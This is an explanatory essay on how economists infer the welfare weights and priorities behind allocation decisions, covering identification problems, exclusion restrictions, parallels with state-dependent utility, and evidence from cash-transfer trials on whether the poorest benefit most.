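# Inferring the values behind allocation decisions: who benefits more and who is favoured

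## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Inferring values from allocations means working backwards from a record of who received a scarce good to the priorities that would make that allocation the best available choice. Governments handing out cash transfers, universities filling places and hospitals ordering their waiting lists do not always give their reasons, and outsiders often struggle to check the reasons they do give. Economists have worked on methods for inferring these priorities since the 1960s, and the newest methods use measurements of how much different kinds of people gain.

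Suppose a clinic has one free place on a rehabilitation course for chronic back pain, and two patients, Marta and Piet, want it. The clinic gives it to Marta. Perhaps the course would help her more than it would help Piet. Perhaps Marta is in severe pain and Piet in moderate pain, and the clinic puts severe cases first even when a moderate case would improve somewhat more. Or perhaps the clinic favoured Marta because she is the head nurse's sister-in-law. An outsider who knows only that she got the place cannot tell which of these reasons explains the decision.

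The reason for the disagreement matters because each calls for a different reply. Someone who thinks the clinic misjudged the benefit can reply with medical evidence, but that evidence won't settle a moral objection to the rule about severe pain. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) point out in *What Do Policies Value?* that a society can agree on who benefits most and still disagree about how much each person's welfare should count.

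### The terms and the model

The *decision-maker* is whoever or whatever allocates the good, such as an official, a written rule, a government or an algorithm. A person's *benefit* is how much better their outcome is with the good than without it. A person's *welfare weight* is how much a unit of their benefit counts for the decision-maker, relative to a unit of another person's. If the clinic is indifferent between one extra pain-free day for Marta and two for Piet, her welfare weight is twice his.

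A high welfare weight can have two sources. *General priority* gives extra weight to anyone in a certain situation, such as severe pain or poverty, so Piet would get it too if his back were as bad. *Favouritism* is extra weight for particular people or groups beyond what their benefit and situation explain. The sister-in-law would keep her advantage over a stranger in the same pain. The literature uses the word more loosely. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a plain-language account by Björkegren and his co-authors, treats a higher weight on poorer households as one type of favouritism, although it is general priority as defined here.

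Most goods affect more than one outcome. The course may bring both pain-free days and days back at work, and an *outcome weight* is how much one kind of outcome counts relative to another. The decision-maker may also place some value on a person getting the good at all, whatever it does for the measured outcomes. This *base value* also includes unmeasured benefits, so far as they are the same for everyone.

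Björkegren and colleagues combine these pieces in one formula. For a person *i*,

V(i) = w(i) × [ b₁ × Δ₁(i) + b₂ × Δ₂(i) + … + a ]

Here V(i) is the value, to the decision-maker, of giving the good to person *i*, and w(i) is that person's welfare weight. Δ₁(i) is the person's benefit on the first outcome, and b₁ is the weight of that outcome. Each other measured outcome has its own benefit and weight. The base value is a. If everyone costs the same to treat, the decision-maker does best by giving the good to people in order of V, highest first, until it runs out. No real ranking follows such a formula exactly, so Björkegren and colleagues add a random error to V to account for mistakes in the allocation and errors in measuring welfare.

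Suppose the course would give Marta six more pain-free days a month and one more day at work, and would give Piet three more pain-free days and four more at work. If both kinds of day count equally, with equal welfare weights and no base value, the two patients tie at seven. If a working day counts half as much as a pain-free day, Marta leads by 6.5 to 5. If it counts twice as much, Piet leads by 11 to 8. The lead changes only because the value of a working day changes, and neither patient is favoured in any of the three cases.

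Suppose the value of a working day is fixed at a half and the clinic picks Piet. Under the formula, that choice makes sense only if his welfare weight is at least 1.3 times Marta's (6.5 divided by 5). The base value can change this ratio a great deal. If it is 100, the sums in brackets are 106.5 for Marta and 105 for Piet, so a welfare weight about 1.4 per cent higher than hers is enough to put him first. Björkegren and colleagues point out that differences in welfare weights explain most of the ranking when the base value is large, and that the benefits also matter when it is small or zero.

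The *implied values* of an observed allocation are the weights under which it would be the best choice. The decision-maker need not have held them. A committee can bargain its way to an allocation that fits a weight of 1.3 on Piet even if no member had that number in mind or would accept it on seeing it. Björkegren and colleagues explicitly allow for allocations that come out of deliberation, with no single policymaker.

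### Measuring the benefit

Statisticians call a benefit in this sense a *treatment effect*, whether the treatment is a drug, a cash grant or a university place. It is the difference between a person's outcome with the good and their outcome without it, and only one of these outcomes ever happens.

Comparing a patient's pain before and after the course can overstate how much the course helped. Suppose a patient like Marta has eight pain-free days a month before the course and sixteen afterwards. Some of the eight extra days would probably have come anyway, because back pain comes and goes, and people tend to seek help when it is at its worst. To measure the effect of the course, we would need to know how she would have fared without it. The closest available substitute is how similar people fared who did not take it.

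Finding similar people is the hard part. The clinic may have turned some patients away because they were too ill for the course, and others may have lacked the motivation to apply. Any difference in outcomes between those who took the course and those who did not would then partly reflect how the groups already differed. A *randomised trial* avoids this problem by using a lottery to decide who gets the good. The groups then differ at the start only by chance, and in a large trial such differences tend to be small. If the groups' outcomes differ greatly by the end, the course is the likely cause.

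Suppose the clinic runs such a trial, and half the patients have had pain for years while the other half developed it recently. Among the long-standing cases, those who took the course end up with sixteen pain-free days a month and those who did not end up with ten. Among the recent cases, the figures are eighteen and fifteen. The average benefit is therefore six days a month for people like Marta and three for people like Piet. The average across the whole trial, 4.5 days, is not much use for judging the choice between them, because it doesn't show which of the two stood to gain more.

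Even then, Marta's six days are a prediction from the results of people who resemble her, because nobody can observe her own benefit. Björkegren and colleagues make these predictions from traits such as income and household size, using either ordinary regression or machine-learning methods that can pick up more complicated patterns. They regard a trial on part of the population, perhaps a pilot, as the easiest source of the estimates. Studies without a lottery could serve in principle, but the analyst has to argue that the people with and without the good were otherwise alike.

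A lottery carries no information about anyone's priorities, because nobody chose the winners. We therefore need a trial, or some substitute for one, to estimate the benefits, and a real decision or a written rule to infer the values.

### How moral theories would set the weights

No trial can establish which welfare weights are right. In *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) define social welfare as a weighted average of individual utilities, where utility is a person's wellbeing or whatever stands in for it, and let a planner choose the weights. They add that equal weights are also a choice and express a view about how benefits should be distributed.

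A utilitarian uses equal weights because a unit of wellbeing counts the same whoever enjoys it, so the place on the course goes to the patient who would gain more. Measuring benefits in money complicates this, because an extra peso usually does more for a poor household than for a rich one. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption, the extra peso adds ten times as much wellbeing for a household with a tenth of the income. A utilitarian who had only the figures in pesos would therefore give the poorer household ten times the weight, without believing that the wellbeing of the poor matters more. Björkegren and colleagues similarly warn that if an analyst treats each additional unit of an outcome as equally valuable when it is not, the estimated welfare weights can partly reflect the difference in value.

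Prioritarians believe that a gain in wellbeing matters more the worse off its recipient is. One way to make this exact is to take the square root of each person's level of wellbeing before adding the results. A small gain to someone at level 25 then counts twice as much as the same gain to someone at level 100. The extra weight depends on how well off a person is, regardless of who they are, so it is a case of general priority.

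Defenders of partiality think the weight given to a benefit may depend on the recipient's relationship to the decision-maker. On this view, parents may put their own child first, and it would be odd if they didn't. Many people accept this only in private life and would still object to the head nurse. A government that gives more weight to its own citizens' gains than to those of foreigners is a harder case, and even people who agree about the nurse can disagree about it.

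An analyst can recover implied values without taking a side among these views. Judging whether the weights were defensible is a separate step, though people usually ask for the weights to make that judgment.

### Who wants to know

VoxDev uses the term "value audit" for a table of the weights that an allocation implies, and names two groups of users. Policymakers can audit a rule already in force or one they are considering. Civil society groups can run an audit without the policymakers' permission. For example, a local charity might audit a proposed vaccine allocation and bring the results to a public hearing. Civil society groups can do this only if someone has published both the rule and usable estimates of who benefits, and an agency with something to hide is unlikely to publish them voluntarily.

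Designers of future rules want to run the same calculation in reverse. They start with weights they are prepared to defend, combine these with estimates of benefit, and derive the allocation. Björkegren and colleagues describe this as a decision aid for policymakers who are not perfectly rational, meaning they may write a scoring formula without seeing what it commits them to. In both directions, someone must first decide which traits may legitimately affect the weights, and that is also partly a moral judgement.

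Disputes about a welfare programme tend to be about cutoffs and points, such as whether a dirt floor should add to a household's score. The hope is that people would argue better if they could see the weights the programme implies, because they could then debate directly how much a poor family's gain should count against a middle-class family's, or a child's health against a household's consumption.

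### From public works to ranked households

The early work grew out of cost–benefit analysis of public investment. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), the Harvard economist Dorfman wanted to put a price on each public objective so that analysts could weigh income for a poor group against other aims. An authority that would give up a dollar elsewhere to raise that group's income by 75 cents in effect values a dollar to the group at $1.33. Dorfman thought that governments make such trades all the time, and that studying which projects they accept and reject should yield at least upper or lower limits on the prices, provided the prices stay stable long enough.

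Dorfman also saw that the study would be hard, because legislators typically choose between two or three versions of a project that differ in many ways at once. One flood-control scheme may protect more property than another and offer better recreation, yet cost more, save fewer lives and generate less electricity. He concluded that a legislature's preference for such a scheme reveals little about how much it values any single objective, though the record of the debate might reveal more.

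In 1968 the economist Burton Weisbrod looked at public projects that government had chosen and worked out what weights on different groups' gains would explain those choices. *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs* (2023) lists his chapter among the early attempts to develop such weights, along with work by Eckstein in 1961 and Feldstein in 1974.

Daniel McFadden then gave the inference a statistical form, first in a theory paper of 1975 and then with data. In *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1976), he studied how the California Division of Highways selected freeway routes. He looked for a decision rule that the agency behaved "as if" it were following, and this report's definition of implied values keeps that caution. The method let him test what form of cost–benefit reasoning the agency used, how it valued indirect costs and benefits, and whether political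 factors influenced the choice of routes.

Two decades later, Fridstrom and Elvik (1997), in *The Barely Revealed Preference behind Road Investment Priorities*, applied a related model to Norway, where regional road administrations had ranked competing projects. A full ranking is more informative than a list of the chosen projects because it shows how each project compares with all those below it. Costs and benefits had a statistically detectable but marginal influence on the ranking, so benefits alone explained little of it.

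Björkegren and colleagues apply the same family of ranking models to people. Their test case is PROGRESA, a Mexican cash transfer programme that ranked households by a poverty score, and they use estimates of what each household stood to gain in consumption, child health and schooling. They present this as a generalisation of research in which economists infer welfare weights from income tax schedules. The tax studies cover one trait, income before tax, and one outcome, consumption after tax. With several traits and outcomes, an analyst can also ask how much a decision-maker cared about health relative to consumption, and whether income was the only trait that affected a household's weight.

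## Why an allocation alone cannot show who is favoured

A record of who received a scarce good shows, at most, how the decision-maker ranked people. In the model from the previous section, that ranking depends on each person's welfare weight multiplied by their benefit. Different combinations of weight and benefit can give the same product, so the ranking alone cannot show whether someone came first because they would benefit more or because the decision-maker gave their benefit more weight.

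The argument is easiest to follow with one outcome, no base value and no random error. If everyone gains something from the good, the value of giving it to person *i* is

V(i) = w(i) × Δ(i)

### The proof

Let *x* stand for a person's traits, such as their income or the severity of their pain, and suppose that both the weight and the benefit depend on these traits. Now take any rule k(x) that attaches a positive number to each combination of traits. Divide every weight by k(x) and multiply the matching benefit by k(x):

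[w(x) ÷ k(x)] × [k(x) × Δ(x)] = w(x) × Δ(x)

The k(x) cancels, so each applicant's V is unchanged, and so are the ranking and every choice the decision-maker would make from any group of applicants. A longer record of decisions doesn't help, because each decision depends only on the products.

Economists call this a failure of *identification*. Data identify a quantity if, with enough data, only one value would fit under the stated assumptions. Here, almost any set of weights fits. Setting k(x) = w(x) makes every weight 1, so a utilitarian could have made the allocation. Setting k(x) = 1 ÷ Δ(x) makes every benefit 1, so the same allocation could reflect only a preference for some people over others.

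Björkegren and colleagues illustrate the problem with a programme that ranks households by income, poorest first. They give three explanations for the ranking. The table shows an example of each using invented numbers, and each cell shows a weight multiplied by a benefit.

| Explanation | Poor household | Middle household | Rich household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher weight on the poor | 3 × 4 = 12 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
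| Equal weights | 1 × 12 = 12 | 1 × 8 = 8 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Higher weight on the rich | 0.5 × 24 = 12 | 1 × 8 = 8 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

In the bottom row, the government gives a unit of benefit four times as much weight when it goes to the rich household as when it goes to the poor one. The poor household still ranks first because it gains twelve times as much. Someone who saw only the ranking might praise the government for favouring the poor, although it favours the rich.

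Equal priority does not prove neutrality either. VoxDev points out that a policy that looks neutral across groups can conceal a strong preference if one group benefits much less. Suppose a clinic gives two groups of patients the same priority score, although the first would gain two pain-free days a month and the second would gain four. Under the formula, the clinic gives the first group twice the weight of the second.

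### What measured benefits add

A trial removes much of this freedom by measuring how much each kind of person gains. If the gains are in units that mean the same for everyone, which may not be true of pesos, we can no longer multiply them by whatever we like. Each choice then limits what the weights can be.

Suppose the clinic gives its one place to patient A and turns patient B away. If that was the best choice under the formula, then

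w(A) × Δ(A) ≥ w(B) × Δ(B), and therefore w(A) ÷ w(B) ≥ Δ(B) ÷ Δ(A)

If A would gain 2 days and B would gain 4, the clinic passed over the larger benefit by choosing A. Under these assumptions, it must give A's gains at least 4 ÷ 2 = 2 times the weight of B's.

If A would gain 4 days and B would gain 2, the ratio is at least 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. This rules out very little, because the clinic would give A the place whether it cared about A's gains a little more than half as much as B's, just as much, or ten times as much.

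Choosing the person who benefits less is far more informative about who is favoured than choosing the person who benefits more. But it sets only a lower limit on how strongly the decider favours that person. If A would gain 2 and B would gain 4, choosing A implies that the decider gives A's benefit at least twice the weight of B's. Giving it 200 times the weight would explain the choice equally well.

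To find an upper limit, we need cases in which the decision went the other way. Let A now stand for all patients in severe pain and B for all patients in moderate pain, and assume that the clinic gives everyone within a group the same weight, though they differ in how much they would gain. On Monday the clinic chooses a patient in severe pain who would gain 2 days over one in moderate pain who would gain 3, so A's weight is at least 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 times B's. On Tuesday it chooses a patient in moderate pain who would gain 4 days over one in severe pain who would gain 2, so the ratio is at most 4 ÷ 2 = 2.

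We know from two decisions that the ratio lies between 1.5 and 2. Further decisions can narrow this range. If a severe case gaining 4 days is chosen over a moderate case gaining 7, the lower limit rises to 1.75. If a moderate case gaining 9 is chosen over a severe case gaining 5, the upper limit falls to 1.8.

Decisions can also conflict. Suppose the clinic took a severe case gaining 2 days over a moderate case gaining 5. The ratio would then have to be both at least 2.5 and below 1.8, which is impossible. Perhaps someone made a mistake, the trial's estimate of one patient's benefit was wrong, or the clinic's weights depend on something besides severity. Ranking models handle conflicts by allowing for random error and estimating the weights that make the whole record most probable, but they cannot show which of the three explanations is right.

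### The exclusion restriction

The limits on both sides came from comparing patients who had the same weight but benefited differently. This comparison requires some trait, such as how long a patient has had the pain, that changes how much patients benefit but not how much the decision-maker values their benefit. The assumption that such a trait exists is called an *exclusion restriction*. In the model of Björkegren and colleagues, at least one of the traits that predict the benefits must be excluded from those that may affect the weights.

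Björkegren and colleagues think such traits exist because preferences tend to depend on fewer details than benefits do. The effect of a cash grant on a family can depend on many details, and a government is unlikely to have a view on most of them. In the Mexican programme PROGRESA, the mix of men and women in a household helped to predict the programme's effects, but they think it unlikely that the policy gave different weight to a child's welfare because of that mix.

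In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, an earlier version of the same work, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) advised analysts to predict benefits from a long list of traits and to justify a shorter list for the weights, since the shorter list determines which kinds of favouritism the method can find. The later version explicitly requires the two lists to differ, for a reason involving the base value.

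Suppose we drop the restriction and let the weight depend on every trait that predicts the benefit. If we set the base value to 1 and all the outcome weights to 0, benefits count for nothing and the formula becomes V(i) = w(i). We can then choose weights to match any ranking. For the ranking in the table, weights of 12, 8 and 4 work. (If the original formula gives some households a negative V, any positive numbers in the same order work.) So even if a government gave every household equal weight and considered only benefits, its allocation would also fit a description in which it ignored benefits and favoured some households over others, and no amount of data on the allocation could rule that description out.

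With the restriction in place, the description makes a prediction that can fail. Two patients in equally severe pain now have the same weight, whatever the history of their pain. If benefits don't count, the two also have the same V, and only chance decides which of them comes first. If the patients who would gain more keep coming first, the clinic's decisions depend on benefits or on something closely related to them.

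Variation in benefit within groups can also reveal how large the base value is. If *a* is the base value, measured in pain-free days, and *r* is the ratio of the weight on severe cases to the weight on moderate ones, then a severe and a moderate case tie when

Δ(moderate) = r × Δ(severe) + (r − 1) × a

Suppose a severe case gaining 2 days ties with a moderate case gaining 5, and a severe case gaining 10 days ties with a moderate case gaining 17. From the first tie to the second, the severe case's gain rises by 8 days and the moderate case's by 12, so r is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. If the base value *a* were zero, the moderate case would need to gain 3 days to tie in the first comparison and 15 in the second. It needs two more days than that in both. Those two days equal (r − 1)*a*, which is half of *a*, so the base value is 4. An analyst who assumed a base value of zero would calculate r as 2.5 from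 the first tie and 1.7 from the second, and the disagreement would be a sign that the model was missing something. If the weights are equal, r − 1 is zero and the base value has no effect, because adding the same amount to everybody's V cannot change the order.

### When the excluded trait does affect the weights

The exclusion restriction is an assumption about the decision-maker's values, which the analyst is trying to discover, and it can easily be wrong. For example, a clinic's staff might feel that people who have been in pain for years have waited long enough. The duration of the pain would then raise a patient's weight as well as their benefit, and the analyst would overestimate how much the clinic cares about benefits.

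Björkegren and colleagues give an example in which this error reverses the conclusion. A policymaker wants to help needy households and places no value on what they do with the money. No survey measures neediness directly, but needy households spend more of a grant on food. Suppose the policymaker gives a needy household a weight of 3 and another household a weight of 1, and the base value is 1. The true values of V are then 3 and 1. Suppose also that the grant raises monthly food spending by 300 pesos in the needy household and 100 pesos in the other. An analyst who excludes the correlates of food spending from the weights can get the same values of V with a weight of 1 for both households, no base value and a value of 0.01 for each extra peso spent on food. The analyst would wrongly report that the policymaker cares about everyone equally and wants people to eat more.

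For this reason, Björkegren and colleagues recommend excluding only traits that are unlikely to stand in for some unmeasured reason to give a household priority. Where it is unclear which traits qualify, they suggest reporting how the results change with different choices. If duration of pain and age both predict the benefit, for example, an analyst can exclude only age from the weights and test whether duration affects them. This test relies on the assumption that age does not affect the weights. If the analyst excludes no traits, the allocation does not separately identify the welfare weights, the outcome weights and the base value.

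### When benefits vary too little

A defensible exclusion does not help if the benefits hardly differ. Suppose every patient would gain exactly four days. Whenever the clinic chooses a severe case over a moderate one, the ratio of the severe case's weight to the moderate one's must be at least 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and further decisions of that kind give the same limit. We learn which group the clinic puts first but not by how much. We also cannot tell whether the clinic values the four days or just values handing out places, since both add the same amount for everyone. Björkegren and colleagues note that their method then reduces to an ordinary analysis of who ranks above whom, in which the benefits play no part.

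Even when benefits vary between people, the outcome weights cannot be identified if two kinds of benefit rise in fixed proportion. Suppose each patient gains exactly one working day for every two pain-free days, so a patient who gains six pain-free days also gains three working days. If only pain-free days count, and each counts 1, the total is 6. If only working days count, and each counts 2, the total is also 6. If a pain-free day counts 0.5 and a working day 1, the total is again 6. The three sets of weights give matching totals for every other patient too, so the analyst cannot tell them apart from any ranking. The welfare weights remain identifiable because the total benefit varies from patient to patient. To separate the outcome weights, the analyst needs some patients who gain mainly pain-free days and others who gain mainly working days.

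In real data, outcomes more often move together closely than exactly. The estimated outcome weights then have very wide margins of error, so an estimate near zero is poor evidence that the decision-maker did not care about that outcome.

### Fixing some values and solving for the rest

An analyst without a credible exclusion can still reach conditional conclusions. Björkegren and colleagues suggest fixing either the welfare weights, or both the outcome weights and the base value, and then finding which remaining values would fit the allocation. For example, the analyst could assume equal welfare weights and solve for the value of each outcome. To solve for the welfare weights instead, the analyst could assume that only health matters or take the relative value of outcomes from medical research.

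The choice between Marta and Piet shows what such conclusions look like. She would gain six pain-free days and one working day, and he would gain three and four. Suppose the clinic picks Piet and there is no base value. If we fix equal welfare weights, the choice implies that a working day counts at least as much as a pain-free day. If we fix the value of a working day instead, we get a lower limit on Piet's weight relative to Marta's:

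| Value of a working day, in pain-free days | Piet's weight is at least |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 times Marta's |
| 1 | equal to Marta's |
| 2 | 0.73 times Marta's |

An analyst who cannot justify choosing one of these rows can report the range. If a working day may be worth between half a pain-free day and two pain-free days, the lower limit on Piet's weight is between 0.73 and 1.3. This range does not show that the clinic values Piet's gains more. To show that, the analyst would have to argue that the clinic values a working day less than a pain-free day.

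A single figure from the same data would rest on an assumption about the value of work. Giving a range makes that assumption visible and lets critics say which row they believe and why.

### The same problem with beliefs and utilities

Decision theorists face the same algebra when they try to infer a person's beliefs from their bets. In the standard theory, a person values a gamble by multiplying the probability of each *state of the world* (each way things might turn out) by the utility of what they would get in that state, then adding up the results. Inferring beliefs is harder when utility depends on the state, for example because money is worth more to a person when they are healthy than when they are ill.

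Mononen's *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity* uses health insurance as an example. A person who buys a policy may think injury is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread it. If a 50 per cent chance of injury fits the person's choices, a 10 per cent chance fits them just as well, provided we multiply the utility of money when injured by five and the utility of money when healthy by five-ninths. Mononen also reads the states as members of a society, so that the probabilities become the weights a planner gives to each member.

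*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2017) discusses Mr Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In one version, he thinks both results equally likely but would enjoy money only half as much without her. A promise of $100 if she lives is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and a promise of $100 if she dies is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. He therefore bets like a man who would enjoy money equally either way and puts her chances of survival at two in three. If his wife relied on his bets to judge her chances, they would mislead her.

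The case goes back to letters between the economist Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage, the statistician behind the standard theory. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) reports that Savage admitted the problem was serious but was prepared to accept it because he had nothing better. The usual response is to assume that money has the same utility in every state. In allocation, the matching assumption would be that everyone benefits equally, so that the ranking directly reflects the weights.

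Others work only with the products. Baccelli explains that these are enough to predict much of what a person will choose, just as V is enough to predict who gets the next place at the clinic. But Baccelli rejects this approach for anyone who wants to know the beliefs themselves, and it is also inadequate for anyone who wants to know what a policy values.

In a 2018 paper, the economist Jacques Drèze describes two remedies, actions that change the probabilities and new information. His example is a sailor crossing from Bermuda to the Azores when a storm is nearby. The sailor may have a safe crossing, minor damage or a broken mast. Taking on extra crew makes a broken mast less likely relative to minor damage, and tomorrow's forecast changes the odds of meeting the storm. Neither is enough to separate the three probabilities from the three utilities, but together they are. The sailor's choices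 only partly identify the probabilities and utilities if the probabilities vary in too few independent ways.

Drèze's remedy assumes that extra crew changes the chance of losing the mast without changing how much the sailor would mind losing it. This is in effect an exclusion restriction, because one factor in the product changes while the other stays fixed. A comparable change for the clinic would be an improved course that helps moderate cases more than before. This changes the benefits but presumably not the clinic's weights, so any reordering of the waiting list shows how much the benefits matter to its decisions.

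*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) supplements a person's actual preferences with those the person would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities, and requires the two to be consistent. Karni and Mongin showed in *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) that this system depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and so does not guarantee a single answer. They argued that an earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler does.

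Baccelli thinks the earlier system works for most cases but has a drawback, because some of the preferences it needs could never be revealed by a choice. Nobody can choose between holding one set of beliefs and holding another. Surveys about allocation have a milder version of this weakness. A survey question can specify the benefits, for instance by asking whether 600 pesos per person should go to one household or 300 per person to another, so the answers bear directly on the weights. But the choice is hypothetical, so respondents can sound generous without giving anything up.

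Tsakas tries to keep using ordinary bets by adding a second event whose outcome does not matter to the person in itself. A woman's husband is paralysed, and she privately puts his chance of recovery at 10 per cent. He joins a trial in which he has an even chance of getting a new drug or a placebo. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she does not care which he took, so her bets on drug against placebo reveal how likely she thinks each is. Suppose her bets imply a 25 per cent chance that he took the placebo if he recovered and a 56.25 per cent chance if he did not. The average of these figures, weighted by her chances of recovery and non-recovery, must equal the known 50 per cent, so she must give recovery a 20 per cent chance overall. Her chance of recovery with the placebo is therefore 0.25 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 10 per cent, which is her original private estimate.

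The method still assumes that she has no stake in drug or placebo once she knows the result, and no bet can test this. Tsakas defends the assumption by arguing that the analyst can pick the extra event after seeing the problem, and so can pick one for which the assumption is believable. He compares this to how econometricians choose instrumental variables. Analysts of allocations can defend their choice of an excluded trait in the same way. He also notes that decision theorists have not settled on any of the earlier solutions as standard.

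*Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) studies people whose choices vary from one occasion to the next. It shows that observing their choices under two sources of information, one strictly more informative than the other, is enough to separate their beliefs from their utilities. Its applications include bias in hiring, loan approvals and medical advice. Mononen argues that the impossibility is specific to expected utility, where values add up across states. Under many models of people who are unsure of the probabilities, choices can identify both beliefs and utilities. This matters for allocation too, because the proof at the start of this section relies on V being a simple product.

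Even where a unique answer exists in principle, the data may contain little information about it. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports a test using simulated choices, for which the true beliefs and utilities were known. The fitted model estimated both with wide margins of error, and its errors in one were correlated with its errors in the other, because a mistake about beliefs could offset a mistake about utilities. Before analysing real allocations, an analyst can run the same check by inventing some weights, simulating the ranking they would produce with the estimated benefits, and seeing whether the method recovers them.

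## Estimating benefits and then weights: the two-step procedure

Björkegren and colleagues infer weights from a ranking in two steps. They first predict each person's benefit on each outcome, usually from a trial. They then search for the welfare weights, outcome weights and base value that make the ranking most probable, given those predictions and an exclusion restriction.

Step one should not use the ranking, so Björkegren and colleagues leave the Mexican programme's poverty score out of the traits that predict benefits. The score determines the ranking, and using it in both steps could create errors that make rank and benefit look related when they are not.

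### Choosing the outcomes and their scale

The analyst starts by listing the outcomes the decision-maker might care about. For PROGRESA, Björkegren and colleagues chose consumption, child health and school attendance, because policy documents emphasised them and earlier studies had found reliable effects on them. The method assumes that any outcome left off the list is either unaffected by the programme or not valued by the decision-maker. If the back-pain course also improves sleep, mostly for severe cases, an analyst who measures only pain will overstate the welfare weight on severe cases. Running the procedure with several sets of outcomes is a useful way to check whether the weights change.

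The scale also has to make the units of each outcome roughly equal in value. On a logarithmic scale, an extra 100 pesos a month is about nine times as large a gain for a household living on 500 pesos as for one living on 5,000. If the two households tie in the ranking and there is no base value, an analyst will find equal weights when working in pesos, but about nine times as much weight on the richer household when working in logarithms. The conversion has to come before the estimation, so the analyst estimates the effect on the logarithm of each household's consumption.

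Some decision-makers want good outcomes rather than large gains. An employer may hire the person who will do the job best, even if the job does little for that person. For such cases, Björkegren and colleagues suggest replacing each person's benefit with their predicted outcome if chosen, and adding up welfare only for the people chosen.

### Predicting each person's benefit

The simplest way to predict benefits is a regression that lets the effect of the good differ by trait. With one outcome *y* and one trait *x*, the equation is

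y = p + q × x + (g + h × x) × T + error

T is 1 for people who got the good in the trial and 0 for everyone else. The term q × x allows for people with the trait having different outcomes even without the good. The predicted benefit of getting the good is g + h × x.

In the clinic's trial, let *x* be 1 for patients with long-standing pain and 0 for recent cases. Recent cases had 15 pain-free days a month without the course and 18 with it, so *p* is 15 and *g* is 3. Long-standing cases had 10 without the course and 16 with it, so *q* is −5 and *h* is 3. The predicted benefit is 3 + 3 × *x*, which gives six days for Marta and three for Piet. With twenty traits, the equation has twenty terms like *q* × *x* and twenty like *h* × *x*, and the analyst runs a separate regression for each outcome.

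This kind of regression adds up the contributions of the traits. If the course helped older patients only when their pain was recent, the regression would not capture this unless the analyst included a term for that combination.

A *causal forest*, which is a collection of decision trees, can find such combinations in the data. To build each tree, the algorithm takes a random subset of the trial participants and splits them by a single trait, such as being over or under 50, choosing the split that makes the estimated effects in the two groups differ most. It keeps splitting the groups until they are small. The estimated effect in each final group is the difference in average outcome between members who got the good and members who did not. To avoid finding chance patterns, the algorithm uses half of the data to choose the splits and the other half to estimate the effects. It predicts a person's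 benefit from the participants who fall into the same final group as that person, and those who do so in many trees count most.

Björkegren and colleagues used a causal forest in the 2022 version of their work. The forest's predicted effects varied less between households than those from a regression, especially for health and schooling. In the later version, they made regression the main method and got similar results with a forest.

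### Why poverty cannot stand in for benefit

Many programmes have a list of who is poor but no trial to measure who gains most. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the poorest gain most, using a trial of cash grants in rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly gave households with thatched roofs in randomly chosen villages about $1,000 each, about three-quarters of what an average household spent in a year.

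The working paper by Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) covers a study of 653 villages. Its main analysis used 4,749 households that met the thatched-roof rule, some in villages that got the grants and some in villages that did not. Interviewers returned 9 to 31 months after the payments were due to start. Using 16 traits, such as household size and livestock, the researchers predicted how each household would fare without the grant and how much it would gain from it. To keep a household's own outcome from affecting its prediction, they split the sample into five parts and made the predictions for each part with models trained on the other four. They repeated this with 150 different splits.

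They then compared the poorest half of the households with the half predicted to gain most. Without the grant, consumption per person was 45 per cent lower in the poorest half. The grant raised annual household consumption by $247 in the poorest half and by $405 in the half predicted to gain most, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Of the poorest half, 26 per cent were also in the half predicted to gain most, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if poverty and gain were unrelated.

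Household size accounts for much of this. The poorest half of households averaged three people, while the half predicted to gain most averaged six. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that a larger household can more easily spare someone for a risky but profitable venture. Households with large gains were also more likely to have taken out a loan in the past year and to have had one refused, which suggests that some had plans but lacked the money for them.

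An official might choose an average household from the poorest half over an average household from the half that gains most. An analyst who assumed that the poor gain most would see no sign of unequal weights in this choice. With the Kenyan estimates, and if there is no base value, the choice implies that a dollar of the poor household's consumption counts at least 405 ÷ 247 = 1.6 times as much as a dollar of the other household's.

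Such a weight may be defensible. Haushofer and colleagues conclude that ranking by poverty alone is unattractive under standard welfare criteria unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive. If a planner could give the grant to half the households and valued every dollar of consumption equally, only 26 per cent of the poorest half would get it. A planner might instead value an extra dollar less the more a household consumes. If that value fell as quickly as it does for a person who would accept a certain $41 in place of an even chance of $100 or nothing, 91 per cent of the poorest half would get the grant.

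The gaps in benefit are less certain than the gaps in poverty. The grant raised assets by $34 more in the half predicted to gain most than in the poorest half, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from $58 less to $123 more. The Kenyan trial is good evidence that poverty does not reliably predict benefit, but weaker evidence that the poor gain less.

The prediction method also mattered. When ordinary regression replaced the forest, the half predicted to gain most had a predicted consumption gain of $821 but an actual gain of $351, only slightly more than the $335 in the half classed as poorest. Selecting the highest predictions also tends to select the largest overestimates, a problem statisticians call the *winner's curse*. Anyone running step one can check for this by grouping people by predicted benefit and comparing each group's prediction with its actual result in the trial.

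Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, looked at five other trials, which tested grants to very poor families in India, job training, small school classes in Tennessee, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. They compared *risk-based targeting*, which serves the people with the worst predicted outcomes first, with serving the people with the largest predicted benefits. In most of the trials, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more, but in the job training trial the trend was flat. Benefits varied so much among people at the same level of risk that very little of this was statistically clear.

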